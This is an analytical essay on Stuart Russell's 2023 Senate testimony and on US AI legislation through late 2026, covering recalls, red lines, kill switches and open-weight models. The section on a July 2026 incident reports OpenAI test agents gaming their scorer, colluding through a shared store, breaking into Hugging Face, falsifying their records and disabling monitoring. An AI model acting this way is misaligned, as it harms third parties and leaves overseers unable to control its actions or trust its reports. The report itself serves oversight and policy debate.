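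Recall encourages companies to be careful only if care can prevent violations. If every company's system will break a rule no matter how much the company spends, recall shuts down the industry. A ban on defamation looks like such a rule, at least for the chatbots of 2023. ChatGPT had falsely reported that a law professor was guilty of sexual harassment and that an Australian mayor had been convicted of bribery.

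Suppose a chatbot holds a billion conversations a day and defames someone in one out of every billion. It has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a day without defaming anyone. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting through a year, it would need a rate below about one in 36 trillion. Testing could not establish a rate that low, because 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in *N* requires roughly 3*N* trials without a failure, which here means more than 100 trillion conversations.

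The remaining option is mathematical proof, which is poorly suited to defamation. Proving that a program will never produce a certain kind of output requires an exact definition of that output. Whether a sentence is defamatory depends partly on whether it is false, and nobody can determine that by examining the program. A company could perhaps come close to a guarantee by blocking every statement about a real person, but the model would then be useless for discussing the news. So no maker of a general-purpose language model could have given the proof in 2023, and it is hard to see how one could now.

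Russell told the senators that developers might say these behaviours are too hard to prevent because language models have no notion of truth. He answered, "This is no excuse," and wrote "so be it" about any provider that could not show that its system met the criteria.

This is sound in principle, since no one has a right to sell an unsafe product just because it is hard to make safe. But regulators of other dangerous technologies usually set a tolerable rate of failure. At the hearing, Russell himself cited nuclear reactors, recalling that the standard had risen from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million. A defamation rule with a very low permitted rate and a duty to correct errors would keep most of the incentive. A rule that AI systems must never defame anyone would have taken every major chatbot off the market. Russell might have accepted that, since he saw no obvious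 fix for the problems of imitation other than giving up on language models as the main route to AGI.

The law has so far been less strict than Russell proposed. An American radio host sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because it had warned users that its answers could be wrong. Russell gave warnings less weight when he discussed liability for open-weight models, saying that nobody would think advice on the packet absolved a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets.

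### Computers that run only what they can check

A recall would not stop criminals who ignore the law. Russell thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software, but the most advanced chips are easier to control because only a few companies make them, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposed computers that would run a program only if they could confirm it was safe, whereas ordinary computers run any program not flagged as malicious.

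At first the hardware might only check for a cryptographic signature from an authorised software producer, as many browsers already do. Later it would use proof-carrying code, an idea that the computer scientist George Necula published in 1997. The programmer supplies a mathematical proof with the program, and the computer checks the proof before running it. Checking a proof is quick and mechanical, even though finding one can take enormous effort. Nobody has to trust the programmer, and no licensing authority has to approve the program.

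The hardware Russell proposed would still need a definition of "safe", which he had told the senators nobody could write. Proof-carrying code suits exact properties, such as that a program never reads memory outside its own area. A language model consists of a fairly short program and billions of numbers, and the dangerous behaviour comes from the numbers. The program could pass every memory check and still produce instructions for making a nerve agent. The hardware could usefully enforce narrower rules, such as which programs may connect to a network. Older chips would keep working for years, however, and Russell admitted that the switch would be a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

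### Where the "red lines" came from

In his July testimony, Russell spoke and wrote of "unacceptable" behaviour. He did not use the term "red lines", which people now often use for rules of this kind.

The term "red lines" appears in a statement that Russell, Bengio and other Western and Chinese scientists signed in October 2023 after a meeting near Oxford. The text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories asked governments to define clear red lines and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, including all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators during training as well as before release.

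Russell (2023) adopted the term himself in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, which he submitted to a Senate forum in December. He asked for proofs that systems would not copy themselves, break into other computers, disclose classified information or defame real people. He extended the kill switch to open-weight models. Every copy would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. He also called it "trivially easy" to remove the safety training from such models. Anyone able to do that could probably remove the shutdown code too.

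In March 2024 a further meeting of the same scientific dialogue, in Beijing, produced the fullest list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increasing its own power and influence;
- substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction;
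- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

Defamation was no longer on the list, and developers could now rely on rigorous tests or quantitative guarantees as well as mathematical proofs. These changes remove much of the objection to Russell's "never", but they leave regulators to argue over what words like "unduly" and "substantially" mean.

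Eighteen months later, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but did not say what the lines should be. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed it, including ten Nobel laureates and a co-founder of OpenAI, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Russell's research centre at Berkeley was one of the three main organisers. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of such an agreement.

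### The break-in of July 2026

By then an AI system had done one of the things on Russell's original list. In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Faults in the test made some of their tasks impossible.

Many of those agents looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, worked from OpenAI's records. Their counts are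 approximate because they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable.

The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. This is close to a textbook King Midas failure, because the agents pursued a passing score when OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill.

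Russell's blunter 2023 rule is better for this case than the Beijing wording. The agents broke into another company's computers, which is enough to violate Russell's rule. Under the Beijing wording, someone would first have to decide whether the harm was serious enough. Hugging Face reported that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

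The kill switch would have done less than Russell hoped, because his proposal requires a provider to use it when it detects a violation, and OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. Most of the agents' activity had ended by then. A shutdown duty depends on monitoring, and the company had also failed to act on several earlier warning signs that models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had also worked on falsifying their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

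Recall fits the case even less well, because Russell's rule removes a system from the market and the model mainly responsible for the attack was never on it. CyberScoop reported that two models carried out the attack, mainly an internal research model that only a few OpenAI staff used, but also GPT-5.6 Sol. In late July the company had said that none of the models involved was intended for public release, according to Fortune (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the later naming of GPT-5.6 Sol, unless the version under test differed from the public one. A recall could have affected GPT-5.6 Sol only to the extent that OpenAI was selling it.

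OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's remedies under four headings: more secure research infrastructure, closer monitoring of models' reasoning, more alignment work, and a stronger incident response process. Withdrawing a model is not among the headings, and it is unclear whether OpenAI retired the internal model.

The October 2023 statement would have covered both models, because it applied red lines during training. But developers run dangerous-capability tests to provoke bad behaviour, and extending Russell's rules to shut down any model that misbehaved in a test would give them a reason to test less. A sensible rule would treat what an agent does inside the test environment as evidence, but require shutdown once the agent reaches a stranger's computers, whether or not the model is for sale.

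No such rule was in force in California, so the state turned to older law. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which cover testing as well as sales. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that Bonta cited OpenAI's own discovery that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

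Other states have also pressed OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which blurs the distinction between experimental and released models that puts this one outside a market recall.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations in other ways, but Bonta's other requests are probably the larger threat. He wants binding orders to change how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from the practices he calls unlawful. Those would come closer to the financial pressure Russell wanted from recall, and they would not depend on the model being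 on sale.

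## How did the senators respond, then and since?

Russell's proposed rules could bind companies only if Congress enacted them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record lists five senators as present, though Jon Ossoff of Georgia does not speak in it. The other four agreed that Congress should act, but they asked mostly about harms that were already visible.

### What each senator asked

Of the senators, Blumenthal most fully accepted the warning about loss of control. In his opening statement he said the country needed an AI agency that would fund research into countermeasures as well as write rules. But his first question was about the 2024 election. Russell replied that someone could give a language model everything a person had ever posted online, ask it for disinformation aimed at that person, and do the same for a million people before lunch. Bengio suggested that only people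 who had proved their identity, ideally in person, should have social media accounts.

Hawley's "true nightmare" was two or three corporations controlling AI. Amodei agreed that press reports that Google had paid $300 million for at least 10 per cent of Anthropic sounded broadly right. Hawley then asked what would happen if Google built Anthropic's chatbot into its search engine and used it to hold people's attention. Amodei said this was not happening at the time, and described how Anthropic trained its model to follow written principles. Hawley replied that what counts as ethical would depend on who controlled the technology.

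In his second turn, Hawley raised the subject of labour. That day's Wall Street Journal had reported on contractors in Kenya who screened descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT, at average rates of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. He also asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which is crucial to the supply of AI chips, would affect the industry. Russell expected "a huge amount of trouble" if it happened tomorrow. Amodei said moving production to the United States would take perhaps five to seven years, but he expected some very dangerous uses of AI in two or three.

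Klobuchar, who chaired the Senate committee working on election bills, doubted that a small label at the end of a fake video would help anyone. Russell suggested a big red frame around AI-generated images. Klobuchar also raised scams in which a caller imitates a grandchild's voice, and researchers' lack of access to social media data. Bengio thought counterfeiting a person should carry penalties at least as heavy as those for counterfeiting money.

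Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. She was also concerned about privacy and the livelihoods of musicians in Nashville. She said the country singer Martina McBride had refreshed a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. Russell wanted a guarantee that chatbots would not retain users' conversations, but he referred her to a colleague on copyright.

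No one asked about AI acting outside human control until all four senators had taken a turn. Blumenthal then asked whether countermeasures were feasible, and later whether the law should require what Microsoft called "safety brakes", a way to shut a system down. Amodei agreed that it should. Blumenthal also pointed out that an AI company could keep an alarming failure secret, whereas aviation has a system for reporting accidents. All three witnesses supported a duty to report, and Russell added that recalls would depend on it.

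Blumenthal liked the idea of recalls, but remembered from his time as Connecticut's attorney general that many consumers ignored them. That problem is smaller for AI than for cars, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can withdraw it from every user at once, although nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Some experts had called for a pause in AI development. Blumenthal did not think one would happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush. He also asked about foreign competitors. Russell, who had visited China the month before, said Americans had slightly overstated the threat, since Chinese developers were mostly building weaker copies of American systems.

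### One agency or several?

Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or at most two things Congress should do right away. Russell asked for an agency and for the removal of systems that broke the rules. Bengio added heavy investment in safety. Amodei wanted testing and auditing in place by 2025 or 2026, mainly because of biological weapons.

Russell argued for an agency on economic grounds. He expected AI to account for most of American output eventually, and thought a technology of that size needed an overall regulator. This is not persuasive by itself, because nearly everything the economy produces already depends on computers, and many separate agencies regulate their uses. Bengio had better reasons. Other governments would need one body to deal with, even if ten agencies might each do useful work. Congress also could not write rules in advance for dangers that nobody yet understood,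 so someone had to be able to add them quickly. The need for speed supports giving a regulator broad powers, though that regulator could be an existing one.

Amodei did not mind whether Congress created a new agency or gave existing ones more power, as long as it acted fast. Blumenthal preferred a new agency but feared that the industry would capture it, which he said had happened to many regulators. He therefore wanted individuals to be able to sue AI companies, and the witnesses nodded.

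Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, took a middle position before the same subcommittee on 12 September, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He supported licences and an independent agency for the most advanced models, but he wanted the Food and Drug Administration to keep approving drugs. He said existing regulators would have to learn to assess AI in their own fields. This division seems the most workable, because no existing agency is a natural regulator for general-purpose models, as the Food and Drug Administration is for medicines.

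### Nuclear bombs, uranium and LLaMA

Blumenthal's last main question in July was about open-weight models. He and Hawley had written to Meta about LLaMA, a language model that he thought the company had first released without considering the risks much. He also mentioned that people had adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent.

Bengio had advocated open source throughout his career and thought only a tiny minority of code was too dangerous to publish. To argue against publishing that code, he quoted Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. He wanted the government to define which models were dangerous. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI, since a rich criminal could use academic code to train a model on a much larger scale.

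Amodei saw room for small and medium open models and thought even the largest ones released so far carried relatively limited risk, but he worried about where the trend was heading. A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, change the model or cut off a user, but it loses these powers once it publishes the parameters. Russell used his comparison with selling enriched uranium in supermarkets to make an argument about liability, and he thought open-source developers should consider whether they too should be held responsible for misuse of what they published. He also wanted a way to trace harmful output back to the model that produced it.

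Hinton's comparison works only for a model as dangerous as a bomb, and according to Amodei, no open model was close to that in 2023. The comparison is a good argument for testing a powerful model before publishing it, since nobody can recall a published model, but a poor one for a general ban.

No defender of open release testified in July. In September William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, told the subcommittee that AI tools should be widely available and not "concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". He also thought it was too late to contain the technology, because its algorithms and many models were already public. Nvidia had an obvious interest in wide availability, since it sold the chips. But the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, also saw some merit in openness. In his *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), from a forum that December, he concluded that competition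 among open-source developers could help improve safety controls if the leading companies changed how they built their models.

Dally's point about concentration ought to have appealed to Hawley, because restrictions on open models give more power to the companies he feared. Bengio shared this concern, and it was one of his reasons for wanting several public laboratories instead of one. But in his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for the December forum, he noted that removing the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 had cost only a few hundred dollars. He argued that a regulator, not a company's chief executive, should decide whether to publish a powerful model.

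### The framework of September 2023

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for legislation. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. The framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have required developers of models as sophisticated as GPT-4, or of AI for high-risk uses such as face recognition, to register with an independent body under a licensing regime. To get a licence, they would have had to test models before release and report serious incidents. People harmed by AI could have sued. The body's staff would have faced strict conflict-of-interest rules to reduce the risk of regulatory capture.

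The framework covered licensing, testing, liability and an agency. It left out Russell's recall proposal and any research on countermeasures, although Blumenthal had asked for such research when he opened the July hearing. Its "safety brakes" meant telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. That would help someone whose loan application was rejected by a program, but it would not stop a runaway system.

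There is no good evidence that Bengio or Russell caused any of this. Blumenthal had read their written testimony, but he named licensing, outside testing and a new entity in his July opening statement, before either man spoke. His office's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023) says only that the framework followed several hearings. It names Amodei, Smith and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not Bengio or Russell.

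### Objections to licences and to talk of extinction

Critics, including Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued that licences would protect large companies from competition. Ng attended the December forum with Bengio and Russell, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. In an interview that October, he had said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source software.

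Microsoft's support for licences is consistent with Ng's suspicion, but also with taking the risks seriously. The main reply is that licences would apply only to very capable models or high-risk uses. Amodei put the cost of training the largest models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and few small firms can afford that. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, raised the opposite objection at the September hearing. He said that companies turn audits and certifications into box-ticking, and that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether some systems should exist.

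Critics also complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. The researchers who wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper said this in March 2023 about an open letter calling for a pause, which Bengio and Russell had signed. Dally called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction" because people could always put a human being between a model's output and anything dangerous. Developers can do this, but they often choose not to. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI had no one between its agents' output and Hugging Face.

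The complaint about neglect does not fit the July hearing well. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the hearing focused "a surprising amount" on threats to humanity's existence, but the whole first round of questions was about other subjects. The senators' own summaries also emphasized other subjects. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, begins with election security, while *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, stresses Big Tech, supply chains and offshored jobs.

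Congress also continued to work on present harms. On the day of the September hearing, Klobuchar and Hawley introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act, which Klobuchar had sponsored with Ted Cruz, became law. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Congress has passed no comparable law on loss of control.

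### A bill with tests but no pass mark

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill that comes closest to addressing the professors' main concern. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require anyone developing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Officials could demand the system's code, training data and parameters. A developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, and publishing an open-weight model would count as a release.

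But under the bill, a developer that took part in testing and handed over what officials requested could lawfully release a model that had failed every test. The bill mentions licensing and a new agency only as topics for a plan that the energy secretary would send to Congress within 360 days. In these respects it is weaker than the framework its sponsors had announced two years earlier.

It does focus much more on loss of control. The definition covers a system that subverts its shutdown mechanism, but also one that merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, so it would include many ordinary software faults.

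The bill also gives some grounds for critics' worries about small companies, because it applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. A start-up that adapted a large open-weight model could therefore have the same duties as the company that trained it. The energy secretary could not change the 10²⁶ threshold unless Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Bengio had asked for rules that could change quickly, but this threshold could easily be years out of date.

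### The bills of late 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, citing that summer's attacks by AI agents. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had warned against smothering innovation and that President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. John Kennedy, a Republican on the 2023 subcommittee, was preparing a bill to require shutdown mechanisms, and Bernie Sanders had one to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators in both parties expected none of these bills to advance. By then Amodei and Altman were themselves saying the industry must slow down.

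The House did little more. Its committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, close to what Bengio had requested in 2023.

By 4 December members of Congress had made three broader proposals, none of which was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the earlier proposals.

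| Proposal | Condition for release | Who tests | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (2023) | A licence | Developers, subject to audits | New independent body |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Taking part in tests | Department of Energy | Left to a later plan |
| FRONTIER | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | New, in Commerce |
| MONITOR | Government approval | Independent organisations | New, in Commerce |
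| SAFE AI | Meeting government standards | Government evaluators inside companies | New, in Commerce |

MONITOR is closest to the licensing that both professors wanted. SAFE AI does the most on liability, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face. It would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a system. That is closer to the recall Russell wanted than a power to block new releases would be. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improved, which no witness at the hearing had asked for.

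Amodei had told the senators that new models should have to pass rigorous tests before release. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent.

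Some oversight now exists without a new law. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to approving models. A White House body called the SI Force has also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A later administration could drop such arrangements much more easily than it could repeal a statute.

SAFE AI has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the new Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, five years after the hearing and at the earliest point in Bengio's forecast.
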